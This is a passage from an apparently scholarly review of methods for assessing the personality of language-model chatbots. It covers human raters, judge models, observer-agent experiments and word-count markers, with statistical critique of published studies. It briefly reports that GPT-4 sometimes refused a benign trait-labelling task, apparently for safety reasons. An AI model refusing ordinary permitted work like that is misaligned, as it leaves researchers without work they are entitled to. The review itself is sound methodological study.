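If the true correlation between people's impressions and a questionnaire is .80, and the questionnaire has a reliability of .90, then one rater per text with a reliability of .30 gives an observed correlation of $.80\sqrt{.30 \times .90} = .42$. Averaging ten raters per text raises it to .68. Someone who saw only the .42 might conclude that people and questionnaires disagree about the trait, when the study mostly needed more raters. Adding texts with one rater each doesn't raise a correlation computed across single texts, but it does help if the researcher first averages the ratings of, say, fifty texts from each model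 and then compares the models.

The correlations in the PersonaLLM table probably have this problem, because their significance levels fit 160 individual ratings better than 32 averages. Jiang and colleagues also report very low agreement among the raters who didn't know the source. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .11 for extraversion and between −.03 and .04 for the other traits. The extraversion figure seems too low given the other results. If single ratings correlate at .64 with the self-report scores and the raters err independently, two raters should correlate at about $.64^2 = .41$. Jiang and colleagues probably used a version of alpha for unordered categories, which treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so .11 is the wrong value to use in the Spearman-Brown formula.

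Reliability also depends on how much the writers differ. If raters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the personas' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.65, one rater has a reliability of .30. If the true scores of default assistants have a standard deviation of only 0.30, the same rater has a reliability of .08, and it takes 45 raters to reach .80. A panel large enough for personas may therefore be far too small for default assistants.

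### Later ratings of chatbots in conversation

Later studies have used conversations instead of stories. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tested whether a more detailed persona helps a model stay in character. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, generated the dialogues. One version got a short persona description, and the other got a card with an inferred Big Five profile, a biography and notes on how the character behaves in different social settings. The study used 30 personas and three scripts (a disagreement at work under a deadline, a conflict in a relationship, and private reflection after a setback), which made 90 pairs of dialogues.

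Three raters judged each pair in random order, without knowing which version was which. They rated from 1 to 7 how faithfully each dialogue expressed the persona's Big Five traits. The average rose from 4.23 with the short description to 4.84 with the card, a gain of 0.61 (95 percent interval 0.40 to 0.82). Ratings of consistency rose from 4.07 to 4.91. Meng and Chen describe the persona text as the only difference, but their settings also list an adapter, a small set of additionally trained weights, for the version with the card. The adapter may therefore explain part of the gains.

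The raters judged how well the dialogue fit the original persona description, which they had in front of them. This is a different and easier task than inferring the persona from the dialogue. A rater could find a dialogue faithful to an "anxious librarian" without being able to tell from the dialogue alone that the character was anxious.

The reliability of the three-rater average was .56 to .61, depending on the trait. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies .30 to .34 for a single rater, so individual raters were only modestly reliable even though they could see the answer. The ratings were reliable enough to detect an average difference over 90 pairs, but they would be weak evidence about any one dialogue.

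Zhang and colleagues prompted five GPT-4o chatbots to be "extremely high" in a different Big Five trait each. The chatbots talked with people between rounds of a game in which both sides chose to cooperate or defect. Three experts in personality psychology, who didn't know the assigned traits, used the 44-item Big Five Inventory to rate a random third of the dialogues. Their average ratings for the assigned traits were 4.80 for conscientiousness, 4.72 for extraversion, 4.61 for openness, 4.55 for agreeableness and 4.53 for neuroticism.

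These ratings are much clearer than those of the GPT-4 stories, as one would expect, because the raters were experts and each chatbot had one exaggerated trait, whereas each story had to convey five at once. But Zhang and colleagues report the experts' ratings only for each chatbot's intended trait. The agreeable chatbot's 4.55 for agreeableness would mean less if the experts also gave it 4.5 for conscientiousness. Its self-report suggests that this could have happened, since it scored 5.00 on agreeableness and 4.50 on conscientiousness before the games. A full table of the five chatbots' ratings on all five traits would show whether it did. The experts presumably gave those ratings, because the questionnaire covers all five traits.

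Human raters are expensive, and many recent studies use judge models instead. For example, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 54 combinations of personality, role and style, using two judge models to score 20 dialogues for each. The paper explicitly does not treat agreement between the judges as evidence that people would give the same ratings, which only human ratings of the same dialogues could show.

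### What can mislead the raters, and how to check

The Spearman-Brown formula counts a mistake that all the raters share as part of $T$, so adding raters doesn't remove it.

Raters can look accurate because the model has repeated the prompt. The word search in PersonaLLM caught terms such as "introverted" but not paraphrases. For example, an unconscientious persona's story mentions that the narrator "wasn't exactly diligent when it came to planning", and a rater who marks this narrator as careless is copying a self-report. The search also missed at least one use of its own terms, since one rated story calls a neighbor "an extrovert". It is better to describe the persona through its history and habits, without trait adjectives, and to ask for text about something other than the writer. For existing stories, someone other than the raters can delete the sentences in which narrators describe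 themselves. If accuracy then falls to chance, the raters were relying on those sentences.

Fluent writing can also create a halo, a good overall impression that raises the ratings of unrelated traits. Half of the 32 personas were low on conscientiousness, so the average rating should have been near 3, but people who didn't know the source gave an average of 3.86. They may have taken GPT-4's tidy prose as a sign that the narrators were conscientious, or GPT-4 may have been poor at writing careless characters. In PsyAgent, the version with higher trait fidelity also got higher ratings for naturalness, 4.81 compared with 4.52.

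When one model plays all the personas, the halo effect of fluent writing tends to raise every score and may leave the ranking of the personas unchanged. It distorts comparisons of default assistants more, because the model that writes best may seem the most conscientious. To check for the effect, a researcher can have an editor polish half the texts without changing the behavior in them, then see whether the trait ratings rise. Separate groups should rate fluency and personality so that one judgment doesn't influence the other.

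Testing how beliefs about AI affect ratings requires a different experiment. Jiang and colleagues varied whether people knew the source, but all their stories came from GPT-4. A study could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text by adding stories by people and randomly labeling half of each kind as human and half as AI. Researchers should debrief the raters afterward and ask what they had suspected, because some will have guessed. Hiding the source makes sense for testing what the text itself conveys, but a study of chatbot users' impressions should tell raters that the text came from an AI, because users know they are talking to one. Even then, raters of transcripts only read the conversation, unlike people who rate a chatbot after using it.

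Most rating forms were designed for rating people. The Big Five Inventory includes talkativeness, but a chatbot may write long replies because it was instructed to be thorough, and it usually can't start a conversation. Raters who must answer anyway will probably rely on their general impression of the chatbot. Their answers will then agree more than the evidence warrants, which makes the form look more reliable than it is. Adding the option "cannot tell from this text" would show which items have this problem. If most raters choose it for an item, the researcher should drop the item or collect text that bears on it.

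## Language models as judges of personality

A judge model costs far less than a human rater and can easily score ten thousand texts. Researchers mostly use general chat models as judges. They put the text and the instructions in a prompt and take the score from the reply. Psychologists call this zero-shot scoring when the prompt contains no example ratings and the model has not been trained for the task.

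### What goes into the prompt

The researcher has to decide how many of the fifty GPT-5 replies the judge reads at once. Giving the judge one reply per prompt produces fifty ratings and shows how much the replies vary. Putting all fifty in one prompt produces only one rating, but the judge can detect patterns that no single reply reveals.

The researcher can define a trait such as agreeableness and ask the judge to rate the writer from 1 to 5, or have the judge fill in a questionnaire about the writer, with items in the third person such as "Feels little concern for others". Items that count against the trait are useful because a judge that agrees too readily will raise the trait score on some items and lower it on others.

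*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete judge prompt. The prompt casts the judge as an expert in Big Five profiling and lists six facets of each trait, such as trust, modesty and sympathy for agreeableness. Scores range from 0 to 120, where up to 40 is low and above 80 is high, and the prompt describes the evidence required for each range. The judge must give more weight to what people did than to how they describe themselves. For each trait, it returns a score, its confidence, three pieces of evidence and a short explanation.

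Even this careful prompt contains two instructions that can conflict when a chatbot shows little evidence of a trait. It lists "minimal evidence of trait" as grounds for a low score, but it also calls for a score between 50 and 70 when the judge has too little information. If a chatbot's replies about spreadsheets show no sign of worry, the judge could give neuroticism a 20 under the first instruction or a 60 under the second. A researcher can avoid this by letting the judge answer "cannot tell", as with human raters.

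Some researchers give the judge example texts with expert scores. The judge can learn from these how to distinguish a 3 from a 4, but if the high-scoring examples happen to be long, it may also learn to give longer texts higher scores.

Finally, the researcher chooses how many ratings to average. Averaging repeated ratings from the same judge and prompt removes only the randomness in the judge's output, which researchers often switch off anyway by setting the model's temperature to zero. They can easily mistake the resulting repeatability for accuracy. Averaging over different models also removes some of each model's quirks.

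### Texts by people who also rated themselves

Nobody knows a chatbot's true agreeableness, so researchers have tested language models as judges mainly on texts written by people. They can then compare the models' ratings with the writers' self-ratings or with ratings from the writers' acquaintances.

The most favorable result comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. People in one sample said whatever came into their heads, and people in the other kept short video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the transcripts for the Big Five. Their scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as, or better than, three established benchmarks: ratings by people who know the person, repeated short surveys during daily life, and machine-learning models built for the purpose. The models differed in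 accuracy, and the average of their scores agreed best with self-ratings. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes.

The University of Michigan's press release for the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports more than 160 participants and claims that the models can be at least as accurate as a person's family and friends. But Wright and colleagues collected no ratings from the participants' own family and friends, as the release later acknowledges. The comparison is with figures from other studies, whose observers saw different people in different circumstances.

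The same team described its procedure in more detail in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), which used the diaries to measure psychological problems. Each day, 108 people spoke for about a minute about the day's most significant event. The average person made 15 recordings of 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated every entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problems, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. The split-half reliability was .70, meaning that scores from two halves of the material agreed fairly well.

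Averaged over the days, the judges' scores correlated at .42 with people's daily self-ratings, ranging from .32 for the hardest problem to .61 for negative emotion. The correlation for day-to-day changes within a person was .28. The average correlation with a questionnaire from the start of the study was also .28, and some scores correlated better with the wrong scale than with the right one. Antagonism, roughly the opposite of agreeableness, was difficult for the judges. Their scores for it were unrelated to clinical interview ratings, but so were people's own daily ratings. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people admit to hostile or immoral behavior when asked about it but don't bring it up when they talk about their day, which would mean, in Funder's terms, that the evidence was not available to the judge.

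Two features make this procedure poorly suited to judging chatbots. Participants answered a diary prompt about how they had behaved and felt, so the transcripts were partly self-descriptions. The judge was also instructed to "Respond as if you are the participant", which meant predicting a self-report. That is sensible when self-report is the criterion, but a language model's self-report is what is in doubt, so the judge should rate what the model did.

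### Why other studies found weaker judges

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models used without further training are not yet suitable for the task. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models on 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the Facebook updates of about 250 people and 14,221 Reddit posts. The models labeled each trait in each text as present (1) or absent (0), and the researchers compared these answers with labels derived from the writers' trait scores. No model beat the best older text classifiers, which typically score about .6 on such tasks, compared with .5 for guessing on an evenly divided set.

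The researchers also compared a minimal prompt with one that added trait descriptions, typical behaviors and lists of adjectives. The longer prompt produced fewer invalid answers, but it also made the judges more likely to answer that a trait was present. GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer, apparently for safety reasons. Openness and agreeableness were easier to detect than extraversion and neuroticism, which is odd because extraversion is usually the easiest trait for human observers to detect.

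Accuracy can hide this kind of bias. Only 2,512 of the 14,221 Reddit posts were labeled "conscientious", so a judge that always answered "not conscientious" would be right 82 percent of the time but would never find a conscientious writer. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each label, which is the share of texts with that label that the judge got right. This judge would have a recall of 100 percent for "not conscientious" and 0 percent for "conscientious".

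Several differences probably explain the gap between the two results. Wright and colleagues had newer and larger models, averaged the ratings of seven of them and used a graded scale. Half of the Reddit posts had 25 words or fewer, which is too little to reveal much about a trait like conscientiousness. The minimal prompt in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* also told the judge to evaluate the text rather than the person, but the labels described the person. If an anxious person wrote a calm post, a judge that correctly found no anxiety in the text was marked wrong.

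Besides model size and prompt, customizing the judge for the assessment can also matter. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement with self-ratings rose as researchers customized the scoring model, and that zero-shot models did worst. A developer with several thousand rated transcripts may therefore get better results by training a judge than by continuing to rewrite its prompt.

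People also did better than models in early tests. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (2023), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 155 Czech participants write four letters of about 200 words each: a job application, a vacation letter, a complaint and an apology. The participants rated themselves on a questionnaire, their partners rated them on the same one, and two outside raters read the letters. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, both the partners and the outside raters beat the model, which often answered "high" and rarely "low". *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of .29 between Facebook users' self-ratings and the judgments GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made from their updates.

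A judge can assess traits more accurately if someone asks the right questions first. Matšenas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people. Each conversation started from a set question about everyday life, such as the person's last disagreement or where they would like to travel. A separate judge then read all 20 transcripts, so that early guesses about a trait couldn't influence the questions. Its scores correlated with people's scores on a 50-item questionnaire at .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness.

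With 33 people, the 95 percent interval for agreeableness runs from about .04 to .64, so the ranking of the traits is very uncertain. Participants also had the conversations before filling in the questionnaire, and talking about their habits for an hour could have brought their answers closer to what they had just said. The judge's conscientiousness scores correlated more strongly with its own extraversion scores than with conscientiousness on the questionnaire, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Participants nevertheless rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so people's ratings of their own profiles are evidently a lax test.

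The questions also mattered in a larger 2024 experiment by Peters and colleagues, as described by Di Cursi and colleagues. Six hundred people chatted with a model, and GPT-4 estimated their traits. The estimates' correlation with self-ratings was about .44 when the chat was meant to assess personality and lowest when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant. Yet when the chatbot is the one being assessed, most researchers would like a judge to read ordinary assistant conversations.

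### Famous people and famous chatbots

The highest correlations come from ratings of public figures rather than unknown authors. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ratings of 226 public figures by GPT-4 and by 600 people on a ten-item questionnaire. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .76 to .87, depending on the trait.

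Part of the difference from .44 is statistical. Averages over many raters contain little random error, and the criterion here was the public's impression, which is easier to match than a self-rating. But because the people rated were famous, the test measures memory at least as much as judgment. GPT-4 learned from a huge amount of text about celebrities and politicians, including interviews, profiles and insults, and much of it explicitly calls them arrogant, warm or erratic. The human raters knew these people through the same media. A model that only remembers how the press describes someone will therefore agree closely with the raters, whether or not it can infer a trait from behavior.

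A judge model has probably learned the reputations of well-known chatbots from articles and forum posts that describe ChatGPT as eager to please or Claude as cautious. If a transcript names the chatbot, the judge can score its reputation instead of its replies. Researchers should remove names, and sentences such as "I'm an AI model made by OpenAI", from transcripts before judging. They can also test for the effect by attaching the wrong name to some transcripts. If Claude's replies get a different agreeableness score when they are labeled as ChatGPT's, the judge is using the label.

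### One hundred subjects with fifteen observers each

Huang and Hadfi, whose self-report results were discussed earlier, ran the fullest test of language models as judges of model output. Their experiment copies the way psychologists collect ratings from a person's friends, relatives and colleagues.

1. The researchers created 100 subject agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each got a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt expressed the levels in adjectives, so that level 2 of extraversion might become "timid, silent, unsociable".
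2. Each subject got 15 observer agents, also GPT-4o: five friends, five relatives and five people from work. The observers had no personality profile, and they didn't see the subject's.
3. For each pair, GPT-4o invented a specific relationship, such as mentor and mentee, and five everyday scenarios in which the subject's personality could show. This makes 7,500 scenarios in total.
4. The two agents talked their way through each scenario. The observer always spoke first, and the conversation ended when both agents indicated that it was over.
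5. Each observer read its five dialogues again and rated the subject on 50 questionnaire items with the usual five-point scale. The subject answered the same items about itself.
6. The researchers averaged the ratings of the 15 observers.

They then compared both kinds of score with the assigned levels and with ratings by people who read some of the dialogues. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the subjects.

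| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | Human rating and self-report | Human rating and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The correlations between assigned level and self-report are high because the subject had the adjectives in its prompt when it answered the questionnaire and only had to repeat them. The observers had to work from the dialogues, so their four correlations of about .85 are impressive. Openness was harder to judge, perhaps because chats between relatives and colleagues offer few chances to show imagination.

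The comparison with people is the most important but also the weakest, because it rests on 16 valid responses. Each participant read five dialogues and filled in the 50 items. At that sample size a correlation has to reach about .50 to differ significantly from zero, so the observers' correlations for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism aren't significant. Neither is the −.25 for self-reported openness, whose 95 percent interval runs from roughly −.66 to .28. The agreeableness result is more certain (.85, with an interval from about .61 to .95), but its interval still overlaps with the one for self-report.

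The pattern holds across subject models. Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, two open models from 2024. Across the original model and these two, the observers' ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings than the models' self-reports did in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the observers' scores were closer to the human scores in all 15. These comparisons probably all use the same small set of human responses, so they aren't 15 independent confirmations.

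### Why the gain levels off at five to seven observers

The average rating came closer to the assigned levels with more observers. Ratings of conscientiousness improved sharply up to five observers and those of neuroticism stabilized at about seven, while ratings of openness hardly improved. Huang and Hadfi recommend five to seven observers and compare this to the small number of people in someone's closest social circle.

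The Spearman-Brown formula explains the plateau without referring to friendship. The correlation between an average rating and its error-free version is the square root of the average's reliability. If a single observer's reliability is .50, this correlation is .71 with one observer, .91 with five, .94 with seven and .97 with fifteen. Most of the gain comes from the first few observers, whatever kind of rater they are. If the observers were less reliable, reaching the plateau would take more of them.

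Each observer rated a different set of five dialogues, so the average over fifteen observers draws on 75 dialogues, while a single observer's ratings draw on only five. The improvement may therefore come from more judges, more behavior or both. A researcher could separate the two effects by having one observer rate all 75 dialogues and having fifteen observers rate the same five. I expect the extra behavior to matter more, since all the observers were copies of one model.

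The observers also took part in the conversations they rated. On average, they rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the subjects rated themselves, a gap of about one standard deviation, and conscientiousness 0.39 points higher. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users biases their self-reports. One of their cases suggests a simpler explanation. "Ethan", who was assigned the lowest possible level of agreeableness, rated himself 1.7 on that trait, while the observers rated him 3.0. In the printed dialogue he is unadventurous and apologetic, but hardly rude. GPT-4o had failed to act out the disagreeable character, and the observers rated the behavior they saw. His partner was a mentor who thanked and reassured him at every turn, which gave him little to be disagreeable about.

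### Agreement with annotators and among judges

*PsyPlay* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an older study of dialogues between role-playing agents, has a weaker result than its agreement rates suggest. It used GPT-3.5 both to play characters with assigned traits and to identify the traits afterward. Three annotators checked 200 dialogues, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them on 499 of 567 trait labels (88 percent). Agreement ranged from 79 percent for extraversion to 93 percent for agreeableness and neuroticism.

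Percentages like these don't correct for chance agreement. If the judge and the annotators each called 80 percent of the characters "high" on a trait, they would agree on 68 percent of the labels even if they chose at random ($.8^2 + .2^2 = .68$). Yang and colleagues then had the same judge, GPT-3.5, filter 8,000 further dialogues, and proposed the 4,745 that passed as a test of other models' ability to detect personality. A more accurate model would lose points on that test wherever GPT-3.5 had been wrong.

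Newer judges agree well with one another, at least when the text contains plenty of evidence. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) repeated their ADHD experiment in a school setting instead of an office. Five models played students with different levels of symptoms, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them without seeing the personas. The intraclass correlation was .92 for written accounts of a school day and .72 for three-turn segments of a free conversation with a friend. When a script steered the conversation to lectures, group work and homework, it was .87. The free conversations presumably drifted to subjects that don't reveal attention problems, so the judges had less evidence.

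The interval for the free conversations runs from .25 to .87, which is surprisingly wide for thousands of ratings. This version of the statistic counts consistent differences in strictness between judges as error, and three judges provide very little information about how large those differences are. Adding judges would narrow the interval, but adding conversations wouldn't narrow it much.

### Positivity, length and family resemblance

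Researchers use "positivity bias" for two different tendencies. A judge may rate any trait "high" too often, as with the richer prompts in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, or it may favor desirable answers. Di Cursi and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-3 that found the second tendency, with too many ratings of high openness and low neuroticism. Neuroticism distinguishes the two, because the first leads a judge to overrate it and the second to underrate it. Reversed items correct for agreeing too readily but not for favoring desirable answers, since a judge that favors them will reject "Feels little concern for others" as readily as it accepts "Is interested in people".

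If a judge overrates every subject equally, the ranking stays the same, but scores near the top of the scale leave little room to show differences. Default assistants are polite, for example, and a judge may give nearly all of them between 4.6 and 5 for agreeableness. Asking the judge which of two replies is more agreeable avoids this problem, because it can't give both the top score.

Length is harder to deal with because it is partly legitimate evidence. Thorough replies are often long, and a judge that rates them as conscientious may be right, but it should not give the same credit for padding. The editing test for fluent prose can check for this by adding empty sentences to half of the replies. Controlling statistically for word count is easier, but it also removes the effect of any real thoroughness that made the replies longer.

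A judge may also prefer text from its own model family because the phrasing resembles its own. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used judges from three companies to avoid depending on one family, but all three judges were also among the five subjects. This overlap at least lets researchers check for the preference. For example, Claude might give Claude's texts 4.4 for agreeableness and GPT's texts 4.2, while GPT gives the same texts 4.1 and 4.3. If Claude were merely more lenient, its scores would exceed GPT's by the same amount for both sets. Instead, they are 0.3 higher for Claude's texts and 0.1 lower for GPT's, and the difference of 0.4 is the two judges' combined preference for their own families.

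The obvious remedy is to exclude judges from the subject's own model family. Different subjects then get different panels, so the researcher first has to correct for each judge's leniency, using texts from families with no judges (DeepSeek and Grok in the school experiment). A preference of this size would hardly matter when comparing personas at opposite ends of a scale, but it could change which of two default assistants scores higher.

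### Errors that all judges share

Own-family preference differs from judge to judge, so a mixed panel dilutes it. If every judge takes long replies for conscientious ones, averaging doesn't help. Write the score that judge $j$ gives to text $t$ as

$$X_{tj} = T_t + B_t + e_{tj},$$

where $T_t$ is the trait as the text really expresses it, $B_t$ the error that all judges make on that text, and $e_{tj}$ the error of one judge. If the three parts are independent, two judges correlate at

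$$\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

so the shared error raises their agreement. The correlation between the average of $k$ judges and the trait is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_e^2/k}}.$$

Suppose the trait accounts for 50 percent of the variance in a single judge's scores, error shared across judges for 30 percent, and the judge's own error for 20 percent. Two judges' scores then correlate at .80, which most papers would report as good agreement. A single judge's scores correlate with the trait at .71, the average of three judges' scores at .76, and the average of an unlimited number at .79.

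Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which GPT-4 and a smaller version of it rated the personalities of 102 people from 15-minute interviews. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at .50 or more, but their correlations with the people's self-ratings were mostly around zero or negative, and the highest was .25, for agreeableness. The self-ratings were a weak criterion because the questionnaire had only two items per trait. Still, two models from one company, trained on much the same text, are likely to make the same mistakes.

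Judges from different companies probably share fewer errors, but they were trained on overlapping text, and researchers can't tell from their agreement how much error they still share. To estimate it, a researcher can have several people rate a random few hundred of the texts and check whether the gap between their average and the judges' average grows with length, polish or cheerfulness. People have biases too, and well-written prose may raise their ratings as much as it raises a model's. For any feature that might raise both, the researcher has to change the feature in the texts and compare the scores.

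## Scoring personality from word use and other countable features

Fluent prose and a cheerful tone can mislead people and judge models. A program that counts words avoids this problem because it makes no judgment, and anyone with the word list can check the result. But nearly all the evidence linking word counts to traits comes from texts that people wrote.

### From a word list to a marker

LIWC, the word-counting program that Jiang and colleagues ran on their persona stories, uses a dictionary that assigns words to categories. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, give examples. "Hate", "mad" and "angry" count as anger words, "help", "thank" and "please" as prosocial words, and "I", "me" and "mine" as first-person singular pronouns. A word can belong to several categories, so "hate" also counts as negative emotion. The score for a category is its share of the text,

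$$\text{share}_c = 100 \times \frac{n_c}{N},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of words from category $c$ and $N$ the total number of words.

To find which categories are markers of a trait, researchers collect texts from many people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, then correlate each category's share with each trait. Some of these correlations will look significant by chance. Sourati and colleagues tested 24 categories against five traits, so they divided the usual significance threshold of .05 by 120.

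The correlations are small. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and covered 52 LIWC categories. The table shows some of the results from its supplement, corrected for unreliability in the personality scores.

| Trait | Counted feature | Correlation with self-report | Correlation with observer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
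| Agreeableness | Anger words | −.14 | −.35 |
| Agreeableness | Swearing | −.10 | −.39 |
| Agreeableness | Positive emotion words | .10 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing | −.11 | −.35 |
| Extraversion | Social words | .08 | .07 |
| Extraversion | Length of text | .03 | .31 |
| Emotional stability | "I", "me", "mine" | −.10 | −.29 |
| Openness | Words of more than six letters | .11 | .09 |

The strongest correlation with self-reports in the analysis is −.14. All 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1 percent of the variance in self-reported traits (a correlation of about .23). They explained 38.5 percent of the variance in observer ratings (a correlation of about .62). In Brunswik's terms, observers rely on words more than the words' ecological validity justifies, at least if self-report is the criterion. For example, they rated people who produced more text as more extraverted,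 although text length was almost unrelated to self-reported extraversion. The observer figures are uncertain because they come from only five samples with 1,637 people. The 95 percent interval for the correlation between swearing and agreeableness, for instance, runs from −.71 to −.07.

### What one count says about one reply

Suppose that a user complains about a lost parcel, and a chatbot gives this invented reply:

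> Sorry, that sounds like an awful day. I hate it when a parcel vanishes. Here is a short letter you can send to the shop today. It states the order number, politely asks for a refund, and gives them one week. Good luck, and thank you for all the details.

The reply has 50 words, and "hate" is an anger word, so the anger share is 2 percent. Suppose anger words make up 0.5 percent of people's writing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The reply is then three standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −.14, the writer's predicted agreeableness is $.14 \times 3 = .42$ standard deviations below average. Without "hate", the anger share would be zero and the prediction would be .14 standard deviations above average. The word expresses sympathy here, but it lowers predicted agreeableness by .56 standard deviations.

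The prediction is also very imprecise. Knowing the anger share reduces our uncertainty about agreeableness by 1 percent, to $\sqrt{1-.14^2} = .99$ of what it was before.

Short texts make word-count scores even less reliable. A chatbot that uses one anger word in every 200 words will use none in a 50-word reply 78 percent of the time, if the words occur independently. Across fifty such replies, it will use 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. That is accurate enough to estimate how often the chatbot uses anger words, but the rate is still only weakly related to the trait.

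### Predictors trained on people's posts

LIWC is a closed-vocabulary method, meaning that researchers decide on the categories beforehand. With an open-vocabulary method, a program looks for any words or phrases that go with a trait. *Profile-LLM* (2025) traces this approach to studies of Facebook and Twitter posts in the 2010s. In its simplest form, the predicted trait score is

$$\hat{T} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

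where $x_i$ is the frequency of word or phrase $i$. The program chooses the weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the questionnaire scores of the writers it learns from, and researchers then test it on other writers. Newer predictors replace the word frequencies with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning and style.

A trained predictor can find useful words that psychologists would not have thought of, but it also learns accidental features of its training data. If anxious students in that data happened to write more about exams, the word "exam" would get a positive weight for neuroticism, and a chatbot that helped someone study for an exam would score higher on neuroticism. The evidence for these predictors is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* notes that an earlier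 meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data left out many studies because they shared datasets such as myPersonality.

Programs can count grammatical features too. *Neurobiber* (2025) describes a fast tool for extracting features such as the frequency of the passive voice. *Experiences Build Characters*, a 2026 paper on the linguistic origins of model personality, uses the share of commands in a model's training text as a proxy for extraversion, and impersonal wording as a proxy for low agreeableness and low extraversion. The paper offers the link between commands and extraversion as a hypothesis, and the measure would rate any text made up mostly of commands, such as a recipe, as highly extraverted.

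### Personas that wrote social media updates

Serapio-García and colleagues recognized that they had validated their questionnaires mostly against other questionnaires, so they also tested whether the scores predicted what a model writes. They used four models, all from 2024 or earlier, each the largest they had tested from its family: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o.

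Each model played 2,250 personas, each of which paired one of 50 short biographies with one of nine levels of a single Big Five trait. The prompt set the level with adjectives and qualifiers, such as "extremely anxious" for high neuroticism. As each persona, the model answered the 300-item questionnaire and, in a separate task, wrote social media updates. A research tool called Apply Magic Sauce then predicted personality from the text of the updates.

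Across models and traits, the questionnaire scores correlated with the text scores at .67 on average, compared with a reported .38 for people. The text scores also rose with the trait level set in the prompt, with average rank correlations from .68 for Flan-PaLM to .82 for GPT-4o. Individual correlations ranged from .47 for openness in Flan-PaLM to .89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire captures latent personality levels that show in the model's behavior.

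The adjectives in the prompt are a simpler explanation. A persona that is "extremely anxious" will agree with questionnaire items about worry and will also write about worry. Flan-PaLM's most frequent words included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous" for extremely high neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" for extremely low neuroticism. A text predictor can easily distinguish these vocabularies. If questionnaire scores correlate with the prompted trait level at .90 and text-based scores correlate with it at .77, the average for the four models, the two sets of scores will correlate at about $.90 \times .77 = .69$ even if only the prompt connects them. This rough calculation shows that a correlation of .67 doesn't require a latent personality.

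Direct copying from the prompt is probably only part of the effect. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) analyzed other persona texts and found that 16 percent of the linguistic patterns came from the prompts. As with the PersonaLLM stories, though, a search for copied words misses related ones, such as "nervous" where the prompt has "anxious".

The comparison with people is also uneven because prompting spreads personas across nearly the whole scale, and a wider spread raises a correlation even when the text predictor is no more accurate. In Flan-PaLM, the median questionnaire score moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest prompted levels. Doubling the spread of the trait among people would raise their correlation from .38 to about .63.

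A stricter test would compare personas whose prompts specify the same trait level and differ only in biography. If the questionnaire still predicted the updates, it would be measuring something beyond the adjectives in the prompts. The most relevant test for default assistants would use many models without personas.

### Why a marker may not transfer from people to models

Word choice can reveal a trait in people because the same disposition affects both their words and their other behavior. An irritable person uses more anger words and also quarrels more. A chatbot's word choice also depends on the task, the requested format, and post-training, in which developers train a model further to give the kinds of answers they prefer. A marker can therefore be as frequent in a chatbot's replies as in a person's writing without indicating the same trait.

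People who use "I" more often tend to report lower emotional stability, perhaps because worry draws attention to the self. A chatbot mostly uses "I" in phrases such as "I can help with that" or "I don't have access to your files". If its developer trained it to write "Here is the file" instead of "I have attached the file", it would use "I" less, and a program that relied on the human correlation would score it as more emotionally stable.

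Swearing is one of the better markers of low agreeableness in people, but default assistants hardly ever swear unless a user asks them to. Swear counts are therefore close to zero for every model and can't show which is more agreeable.

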